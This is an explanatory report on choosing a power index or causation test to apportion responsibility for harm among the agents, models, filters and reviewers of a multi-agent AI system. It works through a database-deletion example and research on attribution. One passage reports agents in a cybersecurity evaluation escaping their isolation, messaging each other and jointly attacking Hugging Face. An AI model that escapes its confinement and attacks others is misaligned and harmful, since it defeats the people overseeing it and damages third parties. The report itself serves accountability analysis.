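# Which power index should apportion responsibility for harm among AI agents and components

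## The problem and the concepts it needs

A power index is a formula that gives each member of a voting body a number for its influence over what the body decides. Game theorists, political scientists and lawyers worked out the best-known ones between the 1950s and the 1980s, mostly with legislatures and councils in mind. The same arithmetic works wherever several parties act and the result depends on which of them acted, and that includes a harm that several AI agents bring about together. One agent issues a damaging command, others approve it, a filter lets it pass, and afterwards somebody has to decide how much each of them contributed. The difficulty is that there are several indices and they disagree. On identical facts, one can put a component first and another can put it last. ("Component" means any part of the system that might receive a share: an agent, a model, a tool, a filter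 or a human reviewer.)

### Where the but-for test fails

The most familiar way to trace a harm to its causes is the but-for test, also called *sine qua non*, which needs no power index. Under this test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, calls the test "painfully inadequate" as a general definition of causation but notes that many legal texts still officially endorse it.

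The but-for test fails when more parties act than the outcome required. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees give the example of three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three do. Any two of them would have freed the jogger without the third, so by the but-for test no walker's effort caused the rescue. By the same reasoning, if the three had together dropped the tree on the jogger, none of them would have caused the harm.

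Engineers who study groups of AI agents encounter this with leave-one-out, a method that replaces one component, keeps the others as they were, and measures how much the outcome changes. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents built on language models all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points whether one, two or three of them give it. Removing any one agent leaves the score at 14, so each agent's measured contribution is zero, even though together they scored 14 points. The measured contributions are also zero if a designer duplicates every role, because each agent's clone can replace it. The example is about credit, but the calculation is the same for harm.

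Harms of this kind have already occurred. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Yet removing almost any one of the 700 would probably not have stopped the attack.

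### A case with five components

A smaller case shows how the measures differ. Component 1 is an agent that can carry out a harmful action alone, such as deleting a customer database. Components 2 to 5 are reviewers, and any three of them can also trigger the deletion by approving it, whatever component 1 does. Component 1 wrongly ordered the deletion, and all four reviewers wrongly approved it. Suppose too that the two routes took effect at the same moment. The case adapts an example by Braham and van Hees, in which a five-person committee adopts a proposal if the first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do.

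Under the but-for test, none of the five caused the deletion, because the database would still have been deleted if any one of them had been absent. The reviewers' approvals are enough without component 1, and if one reviewer is removed, either component 1 or the three remaining reviewers would be enough.

Apportioning responsibility well requires looking at groups of components as well as single ones, and voting theory has terms for this. A coalition is any set of components, whether or not they agreed or planned to act together. To assess a coalition, we suppose that its members act as they did and that a baseline replaces the other components. The baseline might be nothing, another model or correct behaviour, and choosing it is a separate problem. A coalition is winning if its acts are enough to bring about the harm, and losing otherwise. "Winning" is a voting term and does not imply approval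 here.

Five components form 32 coalitions, including the empty one. In the running case, 21 of these win: the 16 that include component 1, the four trios of reviewers, and all four reviewers together. The 11 losing coalitions are the empty one, the four single reviewers, and the six pairs of reviewers.

A list of winning coalitions is a simple game if the empty coalition loses, the coalition of everyone wins, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (Aziz, 2008) states these conditions, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. The third condition excludes any component whose act works against the harm, such as a filter that would have intercepted the deletion order. A system that contains such a component needs a different description.

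Two more terms do most of the work later. A component is critical in a winning coalition if the coalition becomes a losing one without it. A winning coalition is minimal if every one of its members is critical. A few coalitions from the running case show how the terms come apart:

| Coalition | Winning? | Critical members | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | no | – | – |
| {1} | yes | 1 | yes |
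| {2, 3, 4} | yes | 2, 3 and 4 | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | yes | 1 only | no |
| {2, 3, 4, 5} | yes | none | no |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | yes | none | no |

The running case has five minimal winning coalitions: {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. They determine the whole game, because a coalition wins if and only if it contains at least one of them. Aziz proves that a component in no minimal winning coalition is never critical in any coalition, which makes it irrelevant to the outcome. If the system also had a logging tool that only recorded the deletion, the tool would belong to many winning coalitions but no minimal one, so it would never be critical.

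The last row of the table expresses the but-for test in these terms. When every component has erred, a component passes the test only if it is critical in the coalition of all components. Because adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, this means the component must belong to every winning coalition. Aziz calls such a component a vetoer. The running case has no vetoers, and neither does any system with two separate routes to the same harm.

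### The NESS test

Legal theorists repaired the but-for test by applying it within a smaller set of acts. The result is the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described and Richard Wright worked out in detail from the 1980s on. An act is a cause of a harm if it belongs to some set of acts that all occurred and were together sufficient for the harm, but would not have been sufficient without that act. Under this test, each walker is a cause of the rescue, because each belongs to a pair that could have lifted the trunk. In the running case, component 1 qualifies through the set {1}, and reviewer 2 qualifies through {2, 3, 4}, even though reviewer 5 and component 1 were also at work. The test counts all five components as causes, which is surely right.

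Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test does not define "sufficient", and illustrates the problem with a case that Wright also discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The shot killed her, but the poisoning and the drinking look like a sufficient set, with the poisoning as a necessary element, so the test seems to make Claire's act a cause of the death. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and she was not. Halpern finds that this does not help under the most obvious reading of "sufficient", because someone who has drunk the tea dies whether or not she is still alive when the poison takes effect. If that condition can be added, it is also unclear why the set should not include that Pamela had no natural immunity, or that nobody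 gave her an antidote.

Wright counts a set of conditions as sufficient for a result only if a causal law produces the result from them, and not merely because the result follows from them logically. Halpern objects that Wright leaves the notion of a causal law undefined, but Beckers argues that the equations of a formal causal model can serve as Wright's causal laws, although Wright is sceptical of such formal accounts.

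Another of Halpern's examples bears more directly on how one describes an AI system, because it shows that whether something counts as a cause can depend on which alternatives the model allows. One factory discharges 15 units of effluent into a river, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to do the damage. If the first factory could only discharge everything or nothing, the second factory's discharge was not a cause, because 13 units are too few alone and unnecessary when added to the other 15. But if the first factory could have released, say, 4 units, the second factory's 13 would have made the difference, and on Halpern's account they can count as a cause.

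A simple game settles both matters by stipulation. Whoever writes it down must list the coalitions that suffice and treat each component as having either acted or not. The list may still be wrong, but others can see it and dispute it.

The NESS test cannot measure degrees of responsibility. It counts everyone who votes for the winner of an election as a cause of the victory, whether the vote is 11–0 or 6–5, but Halpern observes that each voter seems less responsible for the 11–0 result. In the running case, knowing that all five are causes does not help someone decide whether the agent that could delete the database alone bears more responsibility than a reviewer who needed two others. That decision requires counting sufficient sets, and the counts can depend on whether those sets may include superfluous members, even though this makes no difference to whether someone is a cause in a simple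 game.

### Four indices

*Complementary cooperation, minimal winning coalitions, and power indices* (2009) lists four widely accepted power indices. The Shapley value, called the Shapley-Shubik index in simple games, is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which a component's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely and is based on the number of coalitions in which a component is critical. Its values can be scaled to add up to one across all components, which makes them shares. The Deegan-Packel index divides the total equally among the minimal winning coalitions, then divides each coalition's part equally among its members. The Holler index, also called the Public Good Index, is a component's share of all memberships in minimal winning coalitions.

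The first two indices count every case in which a component is decisive. The other two consider only minimal winning coalitions. Aziz describes Holler's index as Banzhaf's with only the critical positions in minimal coalitions counted. The restriction was originally made for a political reason, that only minimal winning coalitions were expected to form. That reason does not apply to an accident. The five components in the running case were not assembled to divide winnings, and all five acted, so the coalition that formed was the largest possible. Any argument for giving minimal coalitions a special place in apportioning harm has to come from causation.

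The choice has consequences, since component 1's share runs from three fifths under Shapley to one thirteenth under Holler.

### What the share is for

Some people want shares of responsibility so that they know what to repair. *Agents that Matter* (2026) treats attribution as a way to find the bottleneck agents in a group and improve the system, and notes that researchers use both leave-one-out and Shapley values for this. It also found that removing agents one at a time concentrates attribution on roles the structure cannot do without, such as the orchestrator that directs the other agents. A component may therefore receive a large share because its role is central, not because it is faulty. A ranking also does not show how much repair is enough. In the running case, saving the database would have taken correct behaviour from component 1 and from at least two reviewers, so a maintainer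 who fixed only the component with the largest share would see the same deletion again.

Others want to assign blame, which depends on what a party knew or should have known. Halpern's example is a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor may be fully responsible in the causal sense, but perhaps not to blame if he didn't know about the side effect. A lawyer might answer that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked. The same dispute could arise over a reviewer that approved the deletion because of a falsified summary. An index computed only from winning coalitions can't settle it, because the list of coalitions doesn't include what anyone believed.

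The third use is to divide a payment, and it is the only use that requires the shares to add up to a fixed total. Even then, the law may not divide the debt to the victim. In *Environment Agency v Ellis*, a 2008 judgment of the English Court of Appeal, Lord Justice May called it a commonplace that a passenger injured through the negligence of two drivers can recover the whole loss from either of them, but never more than the whole. The drivers then divide the loss between themselves. An index that sums to one suits that division, but it is a poor reason to limit what the passenger can recover from either driver.

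### Influence and contribution

Numerical measures of responsibility are also ambiguous, because they can measure two different things. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining how software behaves, distinguishes forward from backward responsibility. Forward responsibility is each party's power to affect the outcome, considering everything that might happen, and it suits the design of a system. Backward responsibility is what each party did to produce an outcome that has occurred, and it suits an investigation after a failure.

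The forward-looking and backward-looking views give different answers if two facts in the running case change. Suppose that component 1 had behaved correctly and reviewer 5 had refused, while reviewers 2, 3 and 4 approved. On the forward-looking view, the same 21 coalitions could delete the database, and component 1 still has more power to do so than anyone else. On the backward-looking view, the only acts that occurred and were enough to cause the deletion are the three reviewers' approvals. Each approval was necessary, so all four indices assign a third of the responsibility to each of these reviewers and none to component 1. Assigning component 1 three fifths of the responsibility for this deletion would punish it for the permissions it holds.

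In the running case as first described, all five components erred, so the coalitions that could have caused the harm are the same as those whose acts in fact sufficed for it. Each index therefore gives the same numbers on both views. An investigator who identifies the coalitions from the system's design, without checking what each component did, will get the right answer in this case by luck.

Some measures capture only capacity. *AuthorityLens* (2026) proposes one for systems of agents built on language models. It divides a value of one equally among the members of each minimal set of parties that can bring about an outcome, then assigns each party its largest share from any such set, regardless of how often that set acts. If one party can act alone and a second gains the same power, the first party's value stays the same, because it can still do everything it could before. In the running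 case, the measure would give component 1 a value of one and each reviewer a third. The total of two and a third doesn't matter for deciding whose permissions to cut back, but the values would need rescaling before anyone could use them to divide a bill.

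## Defining the components and what replaces a missing one

Before anyone can list the 21 winning coalitions in the running case, someone has to decide that the system has five components, that the loss of the database is the harm, and that a missing reviewer means a missing approval. Changing any of these decisions can change the list, and therefore every index. *Agents that Matter* accordingly treats an attribution score as the answer to one particular query, not as a universal measure of an agent's importance.

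### What counts as a component

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train groups of language-model agents. It defines an agent as anything that takes structured inputs and produces outputs, including language models, other machine-learning models and tools. Two agents may run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. Treating them as separate suits training, because an engineer can adjust one role without touching the others, but it suits an investigation less well. If reviewers 2 to 5 all run on one model, they probably approved the deletion for the same reason, and one could argue that the system had a single reviewer that answered four times. The same incident can therefore produce different shares of responsibility, depending on how the investigator divides the system into agents.

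The investigator also has to decide how far back to look. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, assume that the cutoff is clear. When they assess what Smith's driving contributed to an accident, they ignore the bad temper of Smith's partner at breakfast, although it made Smith drive less attentively. For an AI system, the equivalent of the partner might be whoever wrote a careless prompt or gave component 1 permission to delete databases. An index that sums to one divides the total among the listed components, so that person gets no share unless the investigator lists them too.

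An agent is also distinct from its acts. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, consider the objection that a causal contribution belongs to the vote and not to the voter. They set it aside because each voter in their setting acts only once. An AI agent, however, may send forty messages in a single run, some harmless and one disastrous. Yang and colleagues first compute one Shapley value per agent. They then have a judge label each of the agent's messages by whether it pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution, and divide the value accordingly. Their proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

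### What counts as the harm

The same framework scores each run from 0 to 1 for success. A failed run scores zero, leaving no credit to divide, so Yang and colleagues use Shapley values only for successful runs and locate the first error in failed ones. Apportioning responsibility for a harm therefore requires scoring the harm itself.

A deleted database is easy to identify as a harm, but other outcomes are harmful only by comparison with something. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts an outcome as harm only if the person is worse off than in some alternative outcome and also falls below a default level of well-being, which depends on the context. If a shopping agent misses a discount, the customer is worse off than with a better agent. But if the default is the ordinary price, the agent has done no harm and there is no responsibility to apportion.

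Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why the comparison has to be with what would have happened otherwise. In their example, half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, whereas the second does so in 10% of cases, because it kills a fifth of the half who would have recovered anyway. The paper measures harm against a default action, and the right default depends on the question. For a medicine it may be a placebo, and for a doctor accused of negligence it is standard clinical practice.

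Components may also rank differently when a system is scored on more than one outcome. *Agents that Matter* reports an audit of MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation system in which agents play a triage doctor, specialists, a lead physician and reviewers. The researchers swapped the model behind one agent at a time, from GPT-5-mini to Qwen 3.5, and recorded the change in diagnostic accuracy and in a score for ethical reasoning. The two rankings were nearly reversed. Replacing the specialist's model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered both scores, accuracy by 0.010 and ethics by 0.08.

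The accuracy test had only 100 questions, so a change of 0.010 amounts to one question, and the exact order of that ranking is not very reliable. The ethics results were firmer and useful. When the researchers replaced the models of the three agents that seemed to lower the ethics score while adding little accuracy, the score rose by four percentage points and accuracy held. An incident with two harms, such as a deleted database and a leak of its contents, therefore needs two separate apportionments, because an agent's share of one harm is poor evidence of its share of the other.

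### What stands in for an absent component

In the running case, an absent reviewer is treated as refusing. Suppose instead that the investigator removes the reviewers, and that the platform treats an hour's silence as consent. Removing all four then produces four approvals. The database disappears even if component 1 is also absent, so the empty coalition wins, which the definition of a simple game rules out. The two versions differ only in the baseline, since the components did the same things in both.

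*Agents that Matter* compares four baselines, which it calls intervention protocols. The researchers tested them on PlanCraft (Minecraft-style crafting tasks), WorkBench (office tasks involving email, calendars and customer records), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions answered from a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). Each system had four or five specialised agents, all running on GPT-5.4 in the main experiments. The researchers arranged the agents in four ways. In an independent system, the agents work without communicating. In a decentralised system, they share their findings with each other. A centralised system adds an orchestrator that handles all communication, and a hybrid system has both an orchestrator and direct links between the agents.

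The table shows how evenly the Shapley values are spread over the agents in centralised systems on PlanCraft, measured by normalised entropy. The entropy is 1 if every agent's value has the same size and 0 if only one agent has a nonzero value.

| Protocol | What replaces the agent | What the score measures | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ablation | nothing | dependence on the role | 0.580 |
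| Introspective removal | a language model's estimate of how the others would have done | imagined dependence on the role | 0.422 |
| Model replacement | another model in the same role | dependence on the current model | 0.929 |
| Prompt optimisation | the same model with an improved prompt | room for a better prompt | 0.811 |

The orchestrator accounts for much of the gap between ablation and model replacement. In all centralised and hybrid systems, removing it lowered success more than any other removal, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34 on a success rate that runs from 0 to 1. Switching its model to GPT-OSS-120B changed little (−0.04 to +0.03). The effects of ablation were more concentrated than those of replacement on all four benchmarks when there was an orchestrator, but the order reversed in decentralised PlanCraft systems (0.713 for ablation and 0.469 for replacement).

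Comparing an orchestrator with a competent replacement is a fairer way to assign blame than comparing it with nothing. It resembles the comparison with standard practice that Richens and colleagues suggest for negligence.

Replacing an agent also poses a problem, because the answer depends on the substitute. In a further test on PlanCraft, with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the original model, the researchers tried five substitutes with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The rankings varied with the substitute, particularly near the bottom. The smallest model produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

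A substitute might also repeat the original's mistake. If any other model in the reviewers' place would also have approved the deletion, the database is lost even with all five components replaced, and none of them makes a measurable difference. This result suggests that the investigator should look for something the substitutes share with the originals, such as a misleading summary that they all read, and add its source to the list of components. Comparing each component with correct behaviour avoids this problem, but somebody then has to define what correct behaviour would have been.

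Asking a language model what would have happened without a given agent saves the time and money of a rerun, but the answers can be unreliable. On PlanCraft, such judges disagreed with actual reruns in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the reduced system failed. More capable judges were not reliably better, and GPT-5.4 overestimated the reduced system's success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Detailed rubrics, self-criticism and majority votes over several judgments did not consistently help either. Some of the disagreement is noise in the reruns, since the rank correlation between repeated reruns was only 0.76 to 0.86. But in hybrid PlanCraft systems the judges were close to useless, as their correlation with the reruns was between −0.08 and 0.14.

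The judges did well where the structure made the answer obvious. On LiveCodeBench, only the Coder can write the program, and when the agents worked independently, the judges correctly predicted that a team without it would fail. An investigator could reasonably use such a judge to confirm that a deletion needs somebody with permission to delete. It would be much harder for the judge to determine whether three reviewers would still have approved without the fourth.

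When the goal is to choose which component to repair, the best baseline is the repaired version of that component. An earlier method ranked agents by their Shapley values under ablation and improved the prompt of the top-ranked agent, which gave an average success rate of 44.2%. Ranking agents by the effect of the new prompt instead gave 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values. Removing the Coder, for example, was disastrous, but a better prompt for it raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03.

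The same experiments show when leave-one-out is an adequate shortcut for Shapley values. The rank correlation between the two, averaged over benchmarks and communication patterns, was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the protocol. It was highest where one agent was indispensable. When the researchers kept that agent present throughout, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

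Leave-one-out and Shapley values diverged when agents were redundant. WorkBench had two agents with the same role, handling customer records and email, and the second added nothing once the first was there. Under ablation, leave-one-out gave most agents a value near zero, while Shapley values captured what they contributed to smaller teams. The correlation between the two methods fell to 0.50 in the independent system and 0.10 in the decentralised one. Acting on one ranking instead of the other made almost no difference to later performance, so leave-one-out may be good enough for deciding what to change. That reasoning doesn't extend to dividing responsibility, because several reviewers checking the same action are redundant by design.

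All these baselines treat a component as either replaced or not. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a gradual alternative, the Aumann-Shapley value. It moves every agent's behaviour in small steps from a baseline to what the agent actually did, and adds up the effect of each agent's steps. This suits large populations in which behaviour comes in degrees, but it assumes that the outcome varies smoothly with behaviour, so it doesn't fit a deletion that happens abruptly at the third approval. Somebody also still has to choose the baseline.

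### From a probability of harm to a yes or no

In a simple game, every coalition is either winning or losing. Rerunning language models usually gives a frequency instead, because the same agents may delete the database in one run but not the next. The usual conversion counts a coalition as winning if its probability of causing the harm reaches a set threshold. According to *Complexity of coalition structure generation* (2011), this always produces a simple game if adding members never lowers a coalition's value and the threshold is no higher than the value of the full coalition.

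The threshold matters more than one might expect. Suppose that a database lock sometimes blocks the deletion in the running case. Component 1's order gets past it in 90% of reruns, and approvals by three or more reviewers get past it in 60%. If the two routes succeed or fail independently, together they delete the database 96% of the time. Fewer than three reviewers without component 1 never do. The Shapley shares then depend on the threshold as follows:

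| Threshold | Which coalitions win | Component 1 | Each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | those with component 1 or at least three reviewers | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| 0.8 | those with component 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | those with component 1 and at least three reviewers | 2/5 | 3/20 |
| none (probabilities used directly) | – | 0.71 | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the reviewers get no share of the responsibility, although their approvals alone would have deleted the database more often than not. If the threshold is 0.95, component 1's order counts as sufficient only with their approvals, although the order alone succeeded nine times in ten. Any threshold ignores how far a coalition's probability of causing the harm is above or below it. The Shapley value doesn't need a threshold, because it can average changes in probability directly. The Deegan-Packel and Holler indices do need one, because they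 are built from minimal winning coalitions, so anyone who uses them should check whether nearby thresholds give similar shares.

The condition that adding members never lowers the value can fail in practice. In *Agents that Matter*, 46% of the Shapley values under model replacement were positive, meaning the substitute did better than the original on average. Under ablation, only 7 of 80 were positive, and all 7 were small. Some of these values may be noise, but if they are real, restoring the original agent must have made some teams worse. The same can happen with harm, as with a filter that blocks most harmful commands but missed the one that mattered. A baseline of correct behaviour often removes this problem, because restoring a component's actual conduct then restores its mistake, which usually makes the harm more likely.

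### Counting only the acts that occurred

All five components erred in the running case. When some components behaved correctly, we must also choose whether to count coalitions in which those components err. Felsenthal and Machover examine this choice using a committee of six voters, a to f. A proposal passes if the voters in favour include {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} or {a, e, f}. Suppose the proposal is harmful and everyone except f voted for it. Voters a and b were necessary for it to pass. Voters c and d could each have completed the coalition with a and b. But e's vote could have mattered only if f had also voted in favour.

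Felsenthal and Machover score each voter by dividing the number of winning coalitions in which that voter is critical by the total number of winning coalitions. Anyone who voted against scores zero. These scores are absolute and need not add up to one. The table gives the scores when the count includes every possible coalition and when it includes only coalitions of actual supporters. It also covers a second vote, in which a, b, e and f are in favour.

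| Voter | a, b, c, d, e in favour: all coalitions | a, b, c, d, e in favour: supporters only | a, b, e, f in favour: all coalitions | a, b, e, f in favour: supporters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 9/17 | 1 | 9/17 | 0 |
| c | 3/17 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 3/17 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 5/17 | 0 | 5/17 | 1 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 5/17 | 1 |

In the vote that f opposed, counting all coalitions gives e a higher score than c or d, although e's vote could not have helped pass the proposal given how the others voted. The result for the second vote is worse. The votes of a, e and f were all necessary, and b's vote made no difference because neither c nor d supported the proposal, yet b scores 9/17 and e and f only 5/17 each.

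Felsenthal and Machover rule out such results with the postulate that a voter who was critical in the actual vote must not bear less responsibility than one who was not. Counting only coalitions of actual supporters always satisfies this postulate, because anyone who was critical in that vote belongs to every such coalition and so gets the maximum score of 1.

One argument for the wider count is that holding c responsible already requires imagining something contrary to fact, that d voted against. Holding e responsible requires imagining that f voted in favour, and it is unclear why only the first should be allowed. Felsenthal and Machover tentatively answer that it depends on whether voting no is an act. If it is as much an act as voting yes, the two departures from the facts are on a par. If it is the default, a mere absence of action, it would be unreasonable to blame e because of something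 f did not do.

They compare this with a case in which Ms Borgia poisons Giovanni's mushrooms but forgets to poison his wine. He eats the mushrooms, drinks the wine and dies. Nobody would call the wine a cause of his death just because it would have been a cause if she had poisoned it.

For most AI incidents the narrower count is right, and a baseline of correct behaviour already implies it. If a coalition's members act as they did, {a, e, f} cannot win, because f refused. The wider count makes more sense where neither option is a default, for example when several agents vote on whether to buy or sell an asset, but even then it can violate the postulate. Braham and van Hees also take the narrower view. Felsenthal and Machover were replying to an earlier draft of Braham and van Hees's paper. In the published version, the NESS test explicitly requires every element of the sufficient set to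 have occurred.

### Whether a set of components is enough

So far this report has treated each coalition as a set. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* argues that listing which agents are kept and which are removed does not fully define what is being attributed. The same subset can have different effects if the agents act in another order, messages take another route, or later agents use the output differently. Reruns add a second problem, because removing one agent changes what all later agents read and may change how they respond.

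The running case shows how much this choice can change the result. Suppose the reviewers approved the deletion because of a false summary by component 1. If the investigator removes component 1 and reruns the system, the reviewers see no false summary and refuse. Only coalitions that contain component 1 then win, and every index gives it the whole responsibility. If the investigator removes component 1's order but keeps the approvals as they were, the database is still lost, and the winning coalitions are again the original 21. Under the first method, component 1 is held responsible for misleading the reviewers, while under the second, each approval counts as the reviewer's own decision. Both methods are coherent, but component 1's Shapley share is 1 under the first and 3/5 under the second, even though the same components are absent.

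Writing the missing details into the game answers part of the objection. The formal definition in *Agents that Matter* includes the system's roles, routing and rules for running with agents absent. Yang and colleagues specify that a rerun should replay the original record up to the removed agent's first turn, after which the remaining agents produce new messages with the same random seeds. Such rules make a coalition's value well defined, but they can't make the remaining agents act as they originally did, which the restriction to actual events requires.

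*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes an alternative that needs no reruns. A language model reads the record of a single run and traces each scored part of the final output back to the statements that supported it and the agents that made them. This identifies the minimal sets of agents that sufficed for each part, which determine the Shapley values. In one example, agent B finds key evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E produces the answer directly from B's version. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets none because E didn't need the rewrite.

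The researchers prove that the result equals the ordinary Shapley value if order and hidden information play no role. They also tested the method on 50 medical cases with three agents working independently. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out. The objection about order does not arise when agents work independently, so the test provides little evidence about workflows where order matters.

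The method also depends on the model that reads the record. When the researchers used other models, the individual links overlapped by only 6 to 55% with those their reference model had found. The final rankings of agents stayed similar, however, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. A more serious limitation for apportioning harm is that an agent can contribute little content and still have enough control to bring down the whole system, which happened in some of the researchers' workflows. A reviewer that writes only "approved" adds almost nothing to the text, but it may supply one of the three permissions that the deletion needed.

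## Computing the Shapley, Banzhaf, Deegan-Packel and Holler shares

Once an investigator has settled on the components, the harm and the baseline, they can compute the shares by counting. In the running case as first described, all five components erred, and 21 coalitions win. Five of these are minimal: {1} and the four trios of reviewers.

In the formulas below, $N$ is the set of all components, $n$ is their number, and $v(S)$ is 1 if coalition $S$ wins and 0 if it loses. The difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is 1 when adding component $i$ turns $S$ from a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. The four reviewers have identical roles, so we only need to compute one reviewer's share.

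### Shapley: every order of arrival

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. A year later, he and the economist Martin Shubik applied it to voting in committees. The picture behind it is that the components join one at a time, in random order, and the component whose arrival makes the coalition winning gets everything for that order. A component's share is its average over all orders:

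$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

Five components can arrive in 120 orders. Component 1 is decisive if at most two reviewers arrive before it, so it must come first, second or third. That happens in 72 orders, so its share is 72/120, or 3/5. Reviewer 2 is decisive only if it arrives third and component 1 arrives later. Reviewer 2 arrives third in 24 orders, and component 1 comes later in half of them, so reviewer 2's share is 12/120, or 1/10.

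The formula gives the same result. With five components, the fraction is 1/5 for the empty coalition, 1/20 for each coalition of one and 1/30 for each coalition of two. By joining, component 1 turns the empty coalition, four single reviewers and six pairs of reviewers into winning coalitions, for a total of 1/5 + 4/20 + 6/30 = 3/5. Reviewer 2 does so only for the pairs {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {4, 5}, for a total of 3/30.

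The orders are used only for calculation and need not match the order in which the components acted. In the running case, the two routes took effect at the same moment.

### Banzhaf: every coalition

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published his index in 1965. According to *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of these indices that Felsenthal and Machover published in 2005, the principle of "one person, one vote" drew him to the subject. The British scientist Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same measure in 1946, but hardly anyone in the field noticed. Banzhaf's index ignores order and gives every coalition of the other components the same weight:

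$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The four reviewers can form 16 coalitions. Component 1 makes a difference to 11 of them: the empty coalition, the four single reviewers and the six pairs. Its absolute Banzhaf index is therefore 11/16. The components other than reviewer 2 can also form 16 coalitions, but reviewer 2 makes a difference only to the same three pairs as before, so its index is 3/16. The five absolute indices sum to 23/16. Dividing each by this total gives the normalised index, which is 11/23 for component 1 and 3/23 for each reviewer.

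Shapley and Banzhaf thus count the same coalitions and differ only in the weights. Shapley's formula gives each coalition size the same total weight, here 1/5. Banzhaf's gives the six pairs of other components 6/16 in total and the empty coalition only 1/16. Banzhaf therefore gives a larger share to the reviewers, who matter only when they join a pair.

Each set of weights corresponds to an assumption about how likely the components are to err. The absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that a component makes the difference if each of the others errs independently with probability one half. The Shapley value is the same probability if the others share a single unknown error rate, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The number of reviewers who err is then equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and component 1 makes the difference in three of those five cases. If the reviewers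 all run on one model, a shared error rate is the more realistic assumption. But both assumptions concern what might have happened, and an investigator already knows that every component erred.

### Deegan-Packel and Holler: only minimal coalitions

The other two indices rest on an idea that the political scientist William Riker put forward in 1962, that parties take on no more partners than they need to win. John Deegan and Edward Packel turned this into an index in 1978. They assumed that each minimal winning coalition is equally likely to form and that its members split the spoils equally. If $M$ is the set of minimal winning coalitions and $M_i$ is the set of those that contain $i$, the index is:

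$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{S \in M_i} \frac{1}{|S|}$$

In the running case, each of the five minimal coalitions gets 1/5. Component 1 gets all of the 1/5 for {1}. Each trio's 1/5 is split equally among its three members, giving each 1/15. Every reviewer belongs to three trios, so each reviewer gets 3/15, or 1/5.

Manfred Holler introduced his index in 1982 and worked out its axioms with Packel a year later. Haradau and Napel (2007), in *The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index*, trace the idea back much further, to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. Holler argued that when joining a coalition is costly, people will only form coalitions on purpose if every member matters. He also treated the result as a public good, such as a law that benefits all the members at once. They have nothing to split, so each membership counts in full,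 whatever the coalition's size:

$$h_i = \frac{|M_i|}{\sum_{j \in N} |M_j|}$$

Component 1 has one membership and each reviewer has three, which makes 13 in all. The shares are therefore 1/13 and 3/13.

Haradau and Napel also prove that the number of memberships, $|M_i|$, equals the number of minimal winning coalitions that disappear when component $i$ leaves the game. Removing component 1 eliminates one of the five. Removing reviewer 2 eliminates three, leaving only {1} and {3, 4, 5}. In this sense, Holler's index measures how many separate ways of causing the harm depend on a component.

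### Why component 1 moves from first to last

| Index | Component 1 | Each reviewer | Four reviewers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3/5 (0.600) | 1/10 (0.100) | 2/5 (0.400) |
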